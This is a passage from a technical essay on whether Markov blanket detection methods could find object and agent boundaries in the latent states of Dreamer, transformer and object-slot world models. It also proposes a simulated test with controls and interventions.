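The strength of these effects depends on the gates. Suppose raising one number by 1 would change the candidate value for another by 0.5. Ignoring any change in the gate itself, the second number changes by 0.005 if the gate is 0.01 and by 0.45 if the gate is 0.9. Gates could make two balls' variables interact only during collisions, which would be physically sensible. But averaging the Jacobian over a long recording, as Friston's coupling method does, could make such an interaction look negligible.

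The categorical variables cause a different problem, because each draw is a list of zeros with a single 1, which DMBD's Gaussian noise describes poorly. Methods that need a Jacobian also have trouble, since a random choice among options has no ordinary derivative. Dreamer's training uses a substitute derivative that treats the draw as if it changed smoothly with its probabilities. This helps learning but doesn't measure what happens when a variable switches from one option to another. It would be better to switch the option, rerun the step and compare the predictions.

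If only h were recorded, the inside and outside would appear to receive the same random shock, because a single draw of zₜ can affect every number in hₜ₊₁. Recording z as well removes this problem during imagination, because hₜ₊₁ is then an exact function of recorded quantities, and the prior draws each categorical variable in z independently given h.

With real images, some shared noise remains even if z is recorded. One unexpected image can change many parts of z together, just as an unexpected total changes the estimates of both parcels.

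### Real observations or imagined futures?

A researcher could run the search on latent states computed from real images or on imagined latent states. Imagined data are unlimited, and the model can start from exactly the same state many times with different actions. But imagined data can contain independence that the environment lacks.

For example, suppose two binary parts of z both record whether a coin landed heads, and the result can't be predicted from the memory. With real images, the two parts always agree, but the prior has to draw them separately, so in imagined futures they disagree half the time. Training discourages such duplication because it makes z harder to predict, but doesn't rule it out. If the search put one copy inside a boundary and the other outside, it could find them independent only because the prior draws them separately.

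Imagined futures also drift from real ones. The PlaNet paper points out that the usual objective trains the transition function only on one-step predictions, which doesn't ensure good predictions over many steps when the model's capacity is limited. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's tests, the predictions of models trained on images deteriorated until they were hardly better than assuming nothing would change. On CartPole, all three kinds of model diverged from the true trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

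Velocities were a particular weakness. The probes' errors for them were 3–22% of those from a control with shuffled targets, compared with mostly 0–7% for positions. A blanket test needs velocities because two objects at given positions can be about to collide or moving apart. If the latent state represents velocity badly, its past values may help predict the future even when nothing has crossed the boundary.

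Imagined futures show how the model's own dynamics work, while latent states from real images also reflect the environment. A boundary that appears in both would be more convincing than one that appears only in imagined futures.

### The cost at realistic sizes

The number of elements is a lesser problem. If all 1,536 numbers in the smallest latent state were treated as elements, the search would have to infer about 154 million labels over 100,000 recorded moments, nearly five times as many as Beck and Ramstead inferred for the burning fuse.

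The number of macroscopic dimensions matters much more. The fuse model had 12, which might be enough for CartPole (whose physical state consists of five numbers) but probably not for Minecraft. If DMBD had one macroscopic dimension for each of the 1,536 latent numbers, each matrix inversion would take about two million times as long as with 12. With one for each of the 12,288 numbers in the largest memory, it would take about a billion times as long.

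Storage also grows quickly. At each moment, the software returns a covariance matrix for the macroscopic variables. With 1,536 dimensions, each matrix has 2.4 million entries, so 100,000 matrices would take about 0.9 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Processing the recording in small batches would reduce the memory needed but wouldn't make the inversions faster.

### Building structure into the latent state

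Several recent projects change the model during training instead of searching an ordinary latent state afterwards. None of them tests for Markov blankets, but some would make a search easier.

In *Learning Ad Hoc Network Dynamics via Graph-Structured World Models*, Karacelebi, Sahin and colleagues (2026) gave each device in a simulated wireless network its own memory of 32 numbers and its own random part. All devices use the same recurrent weights, so the number at a given position in the memory probably represents much the same thing for every device. This would largely remove the problem of unlike elements. The researchers trained the model on networks of 50 devices, and the resulting policy kept networks of 30 to 1,000 devices well connected.

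The model doesn't fully separate the devices. Attention lets each device's memory affect all the others at every step, so the architecture doesn't fix any influence between devices at zero. The encoder also mixes in information from neighbouring devices, and the decoder receives only an average over all working devices. Training therefore doesn't ensure that each device's memory describes that device alone.

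*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) learns a graph of links between state variables and penalises the total strength of the links. The penalty could set some links to zero, as a blanket search needs, but a preference for sparse links can also create boundaries when the coordinates can be chosen freely.

In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) start from Dreamer's latent state, which they call unstructured, and learn a mask that keeps only the parts relevant to a task. The mask is meant to select the variables that directly affect the reward and those that affect these variables one step earlier. If the reward depended only on z in the one-way chain, the mask would keep b and z and drop s, even though s affects later rewards through b. On robot control tasks, the selected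 variables corresponded to the true ones. This method is closer to finding the blanket of a chosen target than to dividing a scene into objects, because the reward determines what counts as relevant.

A model may give two actions nearly the same latent future because the images look alike, even though a hidden object ends up in different places. This could hide real influences. In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often futures with different outcomes were further apart in the latent state than futures with the same outcome, where 50% is chance. In a task of pushing partly hidden objects, a recurrent model trained mainly on reconstruction scored 61% and a Dreamer-style model scored 69%. Training the model to separate futures with different outcomes raised the score to 84%, and the robot succeeded in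 74.6% of episodes, compared with 65.1% for the best alternative. The training used outcome labels from the simulator, so the method isn't fully unsupervised.

### Which obstacles have a remedy?

Most of the practical obstacles have at least a partial remedy:

| Obstacle | Remedy | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Actions affect both sides | Choose actions at random and record them as the control signal | An action's effect can depend on the state, but B is fixed |
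| Discrete values in z | Use the probabilities of the options, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did | The probabilities for each variable add up to 1, so one is redundant |
| Gates that open only briefly | Compute couplings separately for different situations | Someone has to decide which situations to separate |
| Unlike elements | Give each number its own emission matrix, or train identical units for each object | The first needs new software and the second a new model |
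| High cost | Use few macroscopic dimensions | A complex environment may need many |
| Widely spaced frames | Retrain on more closely spaced frames | The memory has to last for more steps |

For a linear system, the matrix logarithm can also correct for widely spaced frames without retraining. It turns the chain's one-step matrix back into its Jacobian and restores the missing zero. This requires data on every variable, and the answer may not be unique, because a wheel that makes one full turn between frames looks the same as a wheel standing still. Dreamer's transition function is nonlinear, so the correction would be only approximate.

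The difference between beliefs and the world is harder to remove. In principle, one can sample possible states of the world from the belief instead of using its best estimates. For each total, one would sample a pair of parcel weights from the distribution it implies. Over many totals, the sampled weights would be independent again, because the +1/3 and −1/3 cancel. Testing for a path blanket would require sampling whole trajectories in the same way.

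Dreamer doesn't provide such draws, because its random part is a set of learned codes, not a list of weights or positions. A probe could translate the latent state into a joint distribution over physical quantities, but someone would first have to choose those quantities and supply their true values for training, which is much of the work of finding the objects.

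## Can the search be run on a transformer or object-slot world model?

A recurrent world model has an obvious state, the vector it carries from one time step to the next. A transformer has several candidates, and a search for blankets would mean something different for each. Object-slot models reserve a block of the latent state for each object. These blocks are ready-made elements for the search, so it may only rediscover the model's design.

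### What counts as the state?

A transformer passes tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and an MLP then processes each position separately. To generate a sequence, the model runs the whole stack once for each new token.

In *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, Pakniyat (2026) complains that control theorists routinely confuse the steps from layer to layer with the steps from token to token. World models that predict video also have steps from frame to frame, which are distinct from token steps because one frame can consist of many tokens.

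| What counts as time | What counts as the state | What a blanket would separate |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | The vectors at all positions in one layer | Parts of the calculation behind one prediction |
| Generated tokens | Everything stored about earlier tokens | Parts of the model's record of the sequence |
| Predicted frames | The tokens that describe one frame | Parts of the predicted scene |

If the layers are treated as time steps, the time series is very short. GPT-2 small, Pakniyat's running example, has only 12 layers. Each layer has its own weights, so DMBD is a poor match because it fits the same dynamics to every step. The calculation is also deterministic, so all the variation comes from the input, and neighbouring patches of an image are correlated before they reach the first layer. A blanket found this way might show how computation is divided within the network, but it wouldn't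 necessarily mark the edge of an object.

Many transformers also have a causal mask, which stops each position from using later ones. If a model reads an image patch by patch from the top left, the bottom-right patch can never influence the top-left one, whatever the image shows. The mask therefore puts many zeros in the Jacobian, but these zeros don't establish a Markov blanket. For any position inside a proposed boundary and any position outside it, the mask still lets the later one use the earlier one directly. A search that treated a one-way zero as a missing link would report an object boundary where there is only an effect of patch order.

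If each token is a time step, the state is the key-value cache. For each token, attention computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. The causal mask prevents a new token from changing the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model can store them. Pakniyat proves that this cache is an exact internal state, meaning that the cache and the next token together determine the next prediction and the next cache. Oren, Hassid and colleagues similarly describe the transformer as a recurrent network whose state can grow without limit in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024).

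The cache would be awkward to search. Each new token adds 18,432 numbers to the cache of GPT-2 small, which holds nearly 19 million by the time its context of 1,024 tokens is full. An entry doesn't change once the model has stored it, so its next value depends only on its present value. A one-step test on the old entries would find no influence between them and accept every partition. The old entries influence only new ones, which DMBD can't accommodate because it assumes the same elements are present throughout a recording.

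Much of the cache may be unnecessary. Oren and colleagues used a rule based on attention to drop tokens, and got nearly the same results on some tasks with one eighth of the original cache. Dropping tokens this way would make the state smaller, but the remaining tokens would differ from one input to the next.

### Frames that depend on more than the last frame

Predicted frames are the most natural choice for finding objects because each frame corresponds to a step in the environment. But DMBD assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and attention breaks this assumption by linking each new frame directly to many earlier ones.

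Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer doesn't need to store a ball's speed in the current frame's tokens if it can compute the speed from previous frames. If those tokens contain only positions, the gap between two balls that have just collided gives some information about their speeds. A single-frame test would then report a leak between the balls even though they no longer touch.

A longer state fixes this. Rosas and colleagues prove in *AI in a vat* that the complete history of actions and outcomes always works as a state from which the next step follows. Pakniyat proves a similar result for a language model whose state is its whole context window. A few consecutive frames might be enough in practice, but they would give the search several times as many measurements per element.

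Some world models don't generate frames in order. Li and colleagues distinguish models that predict one step at a time from those, such as V-JEPA, that estimate many future states in parallel. In a parallel model, the calculation for one frame can depend on a later frame. One can still record the predicted frames and search them like a video, but the model has no transition function from one frame to the next, so there are no one-step couplings to measure.

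### Attention changes the couplings

The couplings in Friston's primordial soup depend on distance, but a transformer's depend on the contents of its tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where qᵢ is token i's query, kⱼ is token j's key and d is the number of entries in each vector. The weights that token i gives add up to 1. If only two tokens are available to it and their scores (qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) are equal, each gets a weight of 0.5. If one score is higher by 4, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02.

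A pair of tokens can therefore be strongly coupled for one image and almost uncoupled for the next. When a ball rolls across the picture, different patches represent it, and the important links move with it, so any blanket has to move too. DMBD's labels could follow the ball from patch to patch, but its matrix A stays fixed, so it can't represent two objects that interact only when they meet.

Measuring how the output responds to a change in a token is safer than reading couplings from the attention weights. Attention weights are never exactly zero except where the mask applies, so the analyst has to choose a threshold. A large weight does not guarantee a large influence, because the rest of the network may not use the value that the token receives. Changing a token can also alter its key, which changes the weights of all the other tokens.

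Beck and Ramstead mention transformers once in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, remarking that writing out DMBD's repeated updates as the layers of a neural network would give a variation on the transformer, with the attention variables tied across layers. The comparison makes sense because DMBD's labels determine which macroscopic variable each measurement informs, much as attention determines which tokens exchange information. But it concerns the detector, not the model under study. It might help someone build a faster version of DMBD, but it gives no reason to think that a transformer trained to predict video has blankets inside it, since ordinary attention has nothing like DMBD's rule that keeps internal and external variables apart.

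### Do separate parts of the world get separate subspaces?

Even if the couplings are hard to read, a transformer's vectors might represent different things separately. Much of the evidence comes from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and emits a visible token at each step. The best way to predict the next token is to keep a belief state, here a probability for each possible hidden state.

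Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on such sequences in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). One process had three hidden states, so its belief states lie in a triangle, where they form a fractal pattern. A linear map recovered this pattern from a two-dimensional plane of the 64-dimensional residual stream. In another process, different belief states often lead to the same prediction for the next token. The final layer didn't keep these states apart, but the pattern of belief states reappeared in the concatenated activations of all the layers. A blanket search on a single layer could therefore miss part of what the model represents.

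Large language models do something similar without training on these processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers also edited the part of the residual stream that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good when the edit matched the correct belief, but became much worse when it substituted an unrelated one. So the models use this information, at least for processes that they can predict well.

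Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested how a model handles several objects, which a belief about one hidden state doesn't show. They used five independent processes running at once. Each process emitted its own symbol, and every combination of five symbols had its own token, for 432 tokens in total. A token's number gave no indication that it stood for five separate symbols.

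The model could have represented its beliefs about the five processes jointly or separately. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden space, so a joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135 to account for the same share. Each process also had its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly perpendicular to the others. Results were similar in larger transformers and partly similar in recurrent networks.

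Shai and colleagues then made separate beliefs inaccurate by sometimes replacing the token with a random one. An observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated. The transformers' representations still settled into about ten dimensions early in training, then expanded later if the noise was strong enough. Transformers therefore seem biased toward separate representations, even when these make predictions somewhat worse.

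This is encouraging for a search, because the subspaces could serve as its elements. But independent processes don't need a blanket, and physical objects usually affect one another. In another experiment, closer to that case, each process in a chain depended on the symbols emitted by those before it, and the transformer again kept the processes separate. The tokens revealed all of these symbols, so their history acted as a path blanket between the hidden states. This blanket was in the input, though, not in the model's latent state. If two objects interact through something the camera can't see, beliefs about them will usually be correlated, and representing the objects separately loses information.

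Shai and colleagues found the subspaces by varying the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, which requires knowing the processes in advance. They write that finding the subspaces without supervision will need new tools. A blanket search could be one of them, but it would face a problem that *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes for language models. Several features can look like the corners of a belief triangle when they only cover different ranges of one variable. For instance, separate features for "left", "middle" and "right" might all describe the position of the same ball. A search that treated them as three elements could draw a boundary between parts of one variable.

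### Which patches belong to the same object?

Image models provide more direct evidence about objects. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. With DINOv2, an image encoder that several world models use, the probe was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". The information lay in a low-dimensional subspace, and removing that information made the encoder worse at other tasks. The probe reached only 76.3% with MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in missing patches, so the result depends on how the encoder was trained.

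*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) shows that the encoder is less likely to group two patches of the same object the further apart they are, so grouping is weaker for large objects. The single accuracy figure doesn't capture this pattern. The encoder also tends to group separate objects of the same class, such as two dogs. These groups reflect closeness and resemblance, whereas a Markov blanket depends on what influences what. For example, the encoder might group two identical balls on opposite sides of a room even if they never interact.

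### How object slots work

Object-slot models impose a grouping rather than relying on one to emerge. In slot attention, a fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete for the features of an image. Each slot is updated using the features it wins, and the competition repeats. For video, the slots usually start from their values in the previous frame, which helps each slot stay with the same object.

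*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) builds a world model on such slots. Its encoder, VideoSAUR, turns the 196 patches that DINOv2 produces for each frame into a few slots of 128 numbers each. The model uses seven slots for CLEVRER, a video dataset of colliding objects, because at most six objects are visible at once and one slot can take the background. It uses four for Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. A transformer then predicts the future slots, and any slot can affect any other through attention.

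Predicting the future isn't always enough to make such a model learn interactions, because an object's own past is often a good guide. During training, Nam and colleagues therefore hide the history of some objects, apart from one early frame that identifies them, and the model has to infer what is missing from the other slots. They tested the effect with questions about what would have happened in a CLEVRER video if, say, one object had been absent. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

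| Objects hidden during training | VideoSAUR slots | Slots from another encoder, SAVi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 41.1 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 34.1 |

Hiding objects during training helped a great deal, though the best number to hide depended on the encoder. The VideoSAUR model trained without hidden objects (first row) answered 83% of all questions correctly but fewer than half of these counterfactual ones. It may have relied too much on each object's own past. A blanket search of that model might miss a link between two objects that do interact, because the model never learned the link.

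Slots also make the state much smaller. On Push-T, Causal-JEPA succeeded in 88.7% of planning trials, compared with 91.3% for a model that predicts all 196 patches, but Causal-JEPA used about 1% as many input numbers and planned more than eight times as fast.

Nam and colleagues define a hidden object's "influence neighbourhood" as the smallest set of other variables that predicts the object's state as well as all the other variables do together. This resembles the Markov boundary, or smallest Markov blanket, of a chosen target, but it leaves out the object's own history. The neighbourhood can also include things that the object affects or that share a cause with it. Nam and colleagues note these differences and don't claim to recover causes. They prove that the best possible predictor must use the information in the neighbourhood, but they haven't checked the neighbourhoods on data with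 a known causal graph.

### Would the search find anything new?

Slots solve two of the problems that Dreamer's latent state poses for DMBD. They are separate elements with the same number of measurements, and because one encoder produces them all, a given measurement probably means much the same thing in each slot. There are also few enough slots to test every partition without using DMBD, provided the labels don't change over time. Seven slots, for example, can be labelled external, blanket or internal in only 3⁷ = 2,187 ways.

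A drawback of searching over object slots is that the encoder has already divided the scene. If the search labels each slot as a separate object, it has mostly recovered the number of slots the designers chose. It also can't correct every mistake in the division. If one slot contains two balls, labelling whole slots will never separate them. If two slots exchange objects halfway through a video, the labels may change even though nothing in the scene has crossed a boundary.

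Causal-JEPA's attention lets every slot affect every other, so if two slots turn out not to interact, the architecture didn't force that result. In models that fix the links between slots in advance or penalise dense attention, a missing interaction could be a result of the design.

A search could use these links to group slots into larger things. For example, an encoder might give a robot's arm, its gripper and the cup it holds one slot each, and a search could find that the three affect the rest of the room only through the gripper and the cup. It could also combine two slots that the encoder had used for a single object. But several groupings may fit equally well. DMBD found two common ways to group the balls in Newton's cradle, even though the cradle would be easy to divide into five slots, one for each ball.

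Finding the slots that carry influence between other slots may be even more useful. Suppose a hand moves a stick and the stick moves a ball. If the stick is a path blanket, the hand's history shouldn't help predict the ball once the histories of the stick and the ball are known. Causal-JEPA is convenient for testing this because it was trained with objects missing. One could hide the hand's slot and see whether predictions of the ball get worse. However, the hand would still be visible in one early frame, which might provide some information. The predictions would also get no worse if the model had never learned how the hand affects the ball.

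Changing the action would be a stronger test than hiding a slot, which changes only what the predictor receives. *Do-JEPA* (2026) adds training data in which two runs differ only in the action. With pairs like these, a researcher could move the hand in two different ways and compare the paths of the stick and the ball. If the ball's path changes while the stick's stays the same, the hand must affect the ball by another route, and the stick isn't the whole blanket.

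## Has this been tried on trained models, and how could a result be checked?

Apparently no one has tried this on trained models. Ten searches on 6 December 2026, five on arXiv and five on the wider web, found no study that ran DMBD, Friston's coupling method or Unsupervised Agent Discovery on the activations of a trained network. Such a study may exist unpublished or under another name. But several researchers have divided trained networks into groups by other methods, and their results show what could go wrong.

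### The closest experiments

Training a network on a task with separate parts doesn't ensure that the network has separate parts. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), small networks had to learn four independent functions of their inputs. Their connections separated into modules when each neuron's noise grew with its activity, but not when the noise had a constant size. A linear network that only had to copy its inputs stayed mixed even with the growing noise. Dreamer's deterministic memory has no such noise, so its weights may well stay mixed too.

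Detectors can also disagree about the same weights. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes policy networks trained with a penalty on long connections, which encouraged modules to form. The Louvain algorithm, a standard way to find densely connected groups, split some of these modules, while a modified version kept them whole. Because the training had encouraged the modules, the researchers had some idea of the right answer, which nobody has for an ordinary network.

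The closest work on Jacobians concerns language models. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) grouped the numbers in the residual stream by how their activity correlated across 1,000 text samples. They then compared the groups with each layer's exact Jacobian and found that the groups accounted for more of the Jacobian's variance than random groups of the same sizes. But the effect was largest in OLMo 3 7B before any training, when the correlation-based groups beat the random ones in all 32 layers. The architecture alone can therefore make correlations agree with the couplings in the Jacobian.

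During training, units that correlate with several groups came to amplify small changes more than units that correlate mainly with one. The difference was detectable in none of OLMo's layers at the start of training, 14 partway through and 24 at the end. Fernando and Guitchounts call the units that correlate with several groups "boundary nodes", but they didn't test whether knowing these units' values makes the groups independent, as a Markov blanket requires. They also computed each Jacobian for one token in isolation, which leaves out all influence between tokens.

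*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) comes closer to a causal graph. It describes a method for learning which concepts in a language model's activations influence one another, either instantly or after a delay. Applying Pearl's rule to such a graph could give a blanket for each concept, but it wouldn't show which concepts belong to the same object.

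### Coalitions in hidden states

The nearest thing to a blanket search on hidden states looks for coalitions among AI agents. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, measured the mutual information between the hidden states of every pair of agents. They then looked for the split into A and B that minimises

cut/vol(A) + cut/vol(B),

where "cut" is the mutual information that crosses the split and vol(A) adds up each A member's mutual information with all the other agents. This gives two sides with nothing between them, so it can't find a blanket.

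They trained twelve agents in three groups of four, rewarding each agent for choosing the same action as the rest of its group. In four of five runs, the first split separated one group cleanly from the other two. Further splits recovered all six pairs within the groups every time.

This is weaker evidence of coupling than it seems. The agents are feedforward networks that exchange no messages, so after training each agent's hidden state depends only on its own input. The method found groups of agents that received the same target as part of their input, and that common cause is enough to make their hidden states dependent. Conditioning on the targets would make all twelve agents independent.

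In their control experiment, twelve other agents separately learned to imitate one of three fixed rules, without any contact. Their hidden states formed three clear groups when all the agents received the same inputs, but the groups vanished when each agent received its own random inputs. Shared input can therefore produce groups among agents that never interact. A world model's latent numbers all respond to the same images, so a researcher can't remove this problem by giving each number its own input.

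Berg and colleagues also tried the method on the hidden states for four people's names in the language model Qwen3-0.6B. It recovered the teams described in the prompts in all five runs. But when the team labels contradicted the account of who worked with whom, it grouped the names by label every time. A search of a world model might similarly group two balls together because they share a colour, even if they move independently.

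### A proposed test on a known system

A direct test needs a simulated world whose boundary the researcher already knows. The following design is a proposal with no results yet.

Simulate twelve coloured discs on a table, with four internal, four external and four in the blanket. Give them independent noise and forces that respect the particular partition, with two sensory discs and two active ones. Real discs would push back on whatever pushed them, but simulated ones needn't. Keep every disc in view so that the model has little to guess, and use short time steps. Then train a world model on images of the discs, with random pushes as the actions, and run the same detector on three sets of data:

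1. the discs' true positions and velocities
2. the positions and velocities measured from the images that the model predicts
3. the model's latent state

The first two runs label discs and the third labels latent numbers, so their labels can't be compared directly. One way to translate them is to change each group of latent numbers slightly, decode the result and see which discs move. Each disc then takes the label of the group that moves it most. A probe would be less suitable because it can recover a disc's position from any latent number that correlates with it.

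The adjusted Rand index, which Berg and colleagues also use, is a convenient score for comparing two partitions. It counts the pairs of discs that both partitions put together or both keep apart, then rescales the count so that identical partitions score 1 and random ones average 0. If a partition is correct except that one internal disc and one blanket disc are swapped, it agrees with the true partition on 54 of the 66 pairs, or 82%, but its index is only 0.54.

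The index ignores group labels. This is harmless if the internal and external labels are swapped, because DMBD can't distinguish those two groups when there is only one object. But an otherwise correct partition that swaps the internal and blanket labels would also score 1, so the blanket label needs a separate check.

| True state | Predicted images | Latent state | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
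| Wrong | Any result | Any result | The detector fails on the easiest case, so the other runs mean little |
| Right | Right | Right | The known boundary also appears in the latent state, if the controls rule out other explanations |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model predicts the discs well, but its latent numbers don't divide along the boundary |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong in the same way | The model has learned different dynamics, with a different boundary |
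| Right | Wrong | Right | The decoder or the measurement of the discs is at fault, or the latent result is luck |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong in another way | The model is inaccurate, the detector is unreliable, or both |

Perhaps the most likely outcome is that the partition is wrong only in the latent state, because a network can mix its coordinates freely. This wouldn't mean that the model was faulty. Agreement between the predicted images and the latent state is weaker evidence than it looks, because the decoder computes the images from the latent state.

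### Controls

Three matching partitions could also arise because the detector finds a boundary in almost any set of numbers. One control is to rotate the latent numbers at random and undo the rotation elsewhere in the network, which leaves every prediction unchanged. The rotation mixes numbers that belong to different discs, so a boundary that depends on the network's own coordinates should disappear or fit much worse. If the detector finds an equally good boundary after most rotations, it would probably find one in almost any data. The ELBOs before and after rotation are roughly comparable, because a rotation doesn't stretch or compress the data.

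Surrogate data with the same correlations but no boundary can show whether the detector uses the dynamics at all. The symmetric chain s ↔ b ↔ z provides an example. Change its equations to:

- ds/dt = −2s + 1.5b − z + noise
- db/dt = s − 2b + z + noise
- dz/dt = s + 0.5b − 2z + noise

Now s and z act on each other directly, but the covariance matrix is the same as before, so its inverse still has a zero for s and z. A detector that still reports b as the boundary is relying on snapshots. With this noise, any Jacobian of the form −(I + Q)H gives the same covariance, where H is the inverse covariance and Q is any matrix equal to minus its transpose. One can therefore build a surrogate by keeping the covariance measured in a latent state and choosing Q at random. The surrogate shouldn't also keep the correlations between successive time steps, because in a linear system those determine the couplings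 and would bring back any boundary in the original.

An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of the boundary comes from the architecture and the images. The images already show discs that move according to the boundary, and random weights may preserve some of that pattern. After finding a strong effect in the untrained OLMo, Fernando and Guitchounts recommended that similar studies report this baseline whenever they can. Similarly, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) defines a network as having a world model only if the representation isn't a trivial consequence of its data or task.

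Repeated runs are useful only if the researcher reports how closely they agree. Beck and Ramstead showed only the run with the highest ELBO, which hides any disagreement among the others. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times on a network of language-model modules, counted how often each pair of modules landed in the same group, and clustered the counts. Users of DMBD could do the same with ten runs and report the average adjusted Rand index over all 45 pairs of runs. They should also retrain the world model from several random starts, because repeated searches of one network show only whether the search is consistent. Even perfect agreement wouldn't establish that the boundary is real, because a detector's built-in biases can produce the same boundary every time, whatever the data.

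Comparing DMBD with a version that lacks the zero blocks in A would test the blanket structure itself. Both versions should keep the zeros in the emission matrices and be scored on how well they predict the next step in recordings that neither has used. The extra coefficients in the version without the zero blocks will usually improve the fit to the training data, but they should improve predictions on new data only if they capture a real effect. If DMBD predicts at least as well, the data are consistent with a blanket. Widely spaced frames would favour the version without the zero blocks even if the blanket were real.

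### Changing the latent state

Even with these controls, correlations can't always show what influences what. If an unexpected image changes an external latent number at once and an internal one a step later, the first will predict the second without affecting it. And if two latent numbers always have the same value, no recording can show which of them the rest of the network uses.

Researchers have used interventions to find agents. According to DeepMind's (2022) summary, *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, bases its definition of an agent on causal discovery experiments, which change part of a system and record what else changes.

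A trained network is easy to experiment on:

1. Encode a real sequence of images, run the model forward with a fixed list of actions, and record the latent state at every step.
2. Return to the same starting point and change the internal latents.
3. Run the model forward again with the same actions and random draws, resetting the blanket latents to their recorded values at every step.
4. Compare the external latents in the two runs.

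Any difference in the external latents must come from an influence that bypassed the blanket. Without the resets, the change could reach the external latents through the blanket, as it should in a system with a boundary. The test should then be repeated in the other direction, by changing the external latents.

A run without the resets would also help, by showing whether the change has any effect. In that run, the blanket latents should respond first and the external ones later. Without this check, a model that barely responds to anything would pass the test for the wrong reason.

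The intervention test detects only direct influence, but a path blanket rules out more than that. The original symmetric chain passes the test even though b isn't a path blanket there, because observing b's path makes s and z dependent, but setting it by intervention doesn't. A researcher looking for a path blanket must therefore also change the internal and external latents separately and check that no blanket latent responds to both.

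An edited latent state may lie outside the range the model was trained on. Suppose Dreamer's memory and its random part both record a disc's position, and the edit changes only one of them. The model then starts with two conflicting positions for the disc, and the external latents may change because its predictions have become unreliable.

A safer edit replaces the internal latents with those from another recorded moment when the blanket latents had nearly the same values. For a state blanket, the new combinations follow the same distribution as the natural ones, because the internal and external latents are independent given the blanket. For a path blanket, the blanket's recent history has to match as well, and close matches may be hard to find. With the simulated discs, one can also move the internal discs, encode the new images and check whether the latents change as they did in the edit.

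### A boundary is not enough for an agent

A rock could pass all of these tests, because its interior and surroundings affect each other mainly through its surface, and its boundary may last longer than a person's.

In *Dr. Jeff Beck*, an interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Beck regards the difference between objects and agents as one of degree. He describes an agent as a very sophisticated object, with internal states that represent things over long timescales and policies that depend on context. One could estimate these properties from the latents inside a boundary, for example by measuring how long a past input keeps affecting the active variables. But if the difference is one of degree, these measurements would not give a cutoff for calling something an agent.

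Kenton and colleagues offer a sharper criterion. According to DeepMind's summary, agents are systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions on the world change. The simulation could include a rock-like lump and a controller that steers towards a light, each with its own boundary. If the steering were reversed, the lump would be unaffected, a learning controller would start steering the other way, and a controller with a fixed rule would move away from the light. The fixed-rule controller might still adapt if the experiment also included the process that trained it, so the result depends on how much of the system the experiment covers.

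The reversal has to happen in the simulator first, because a world model trained only on normal steering has no data on how the controller adapts to it, and its prediction would be extrapolation.
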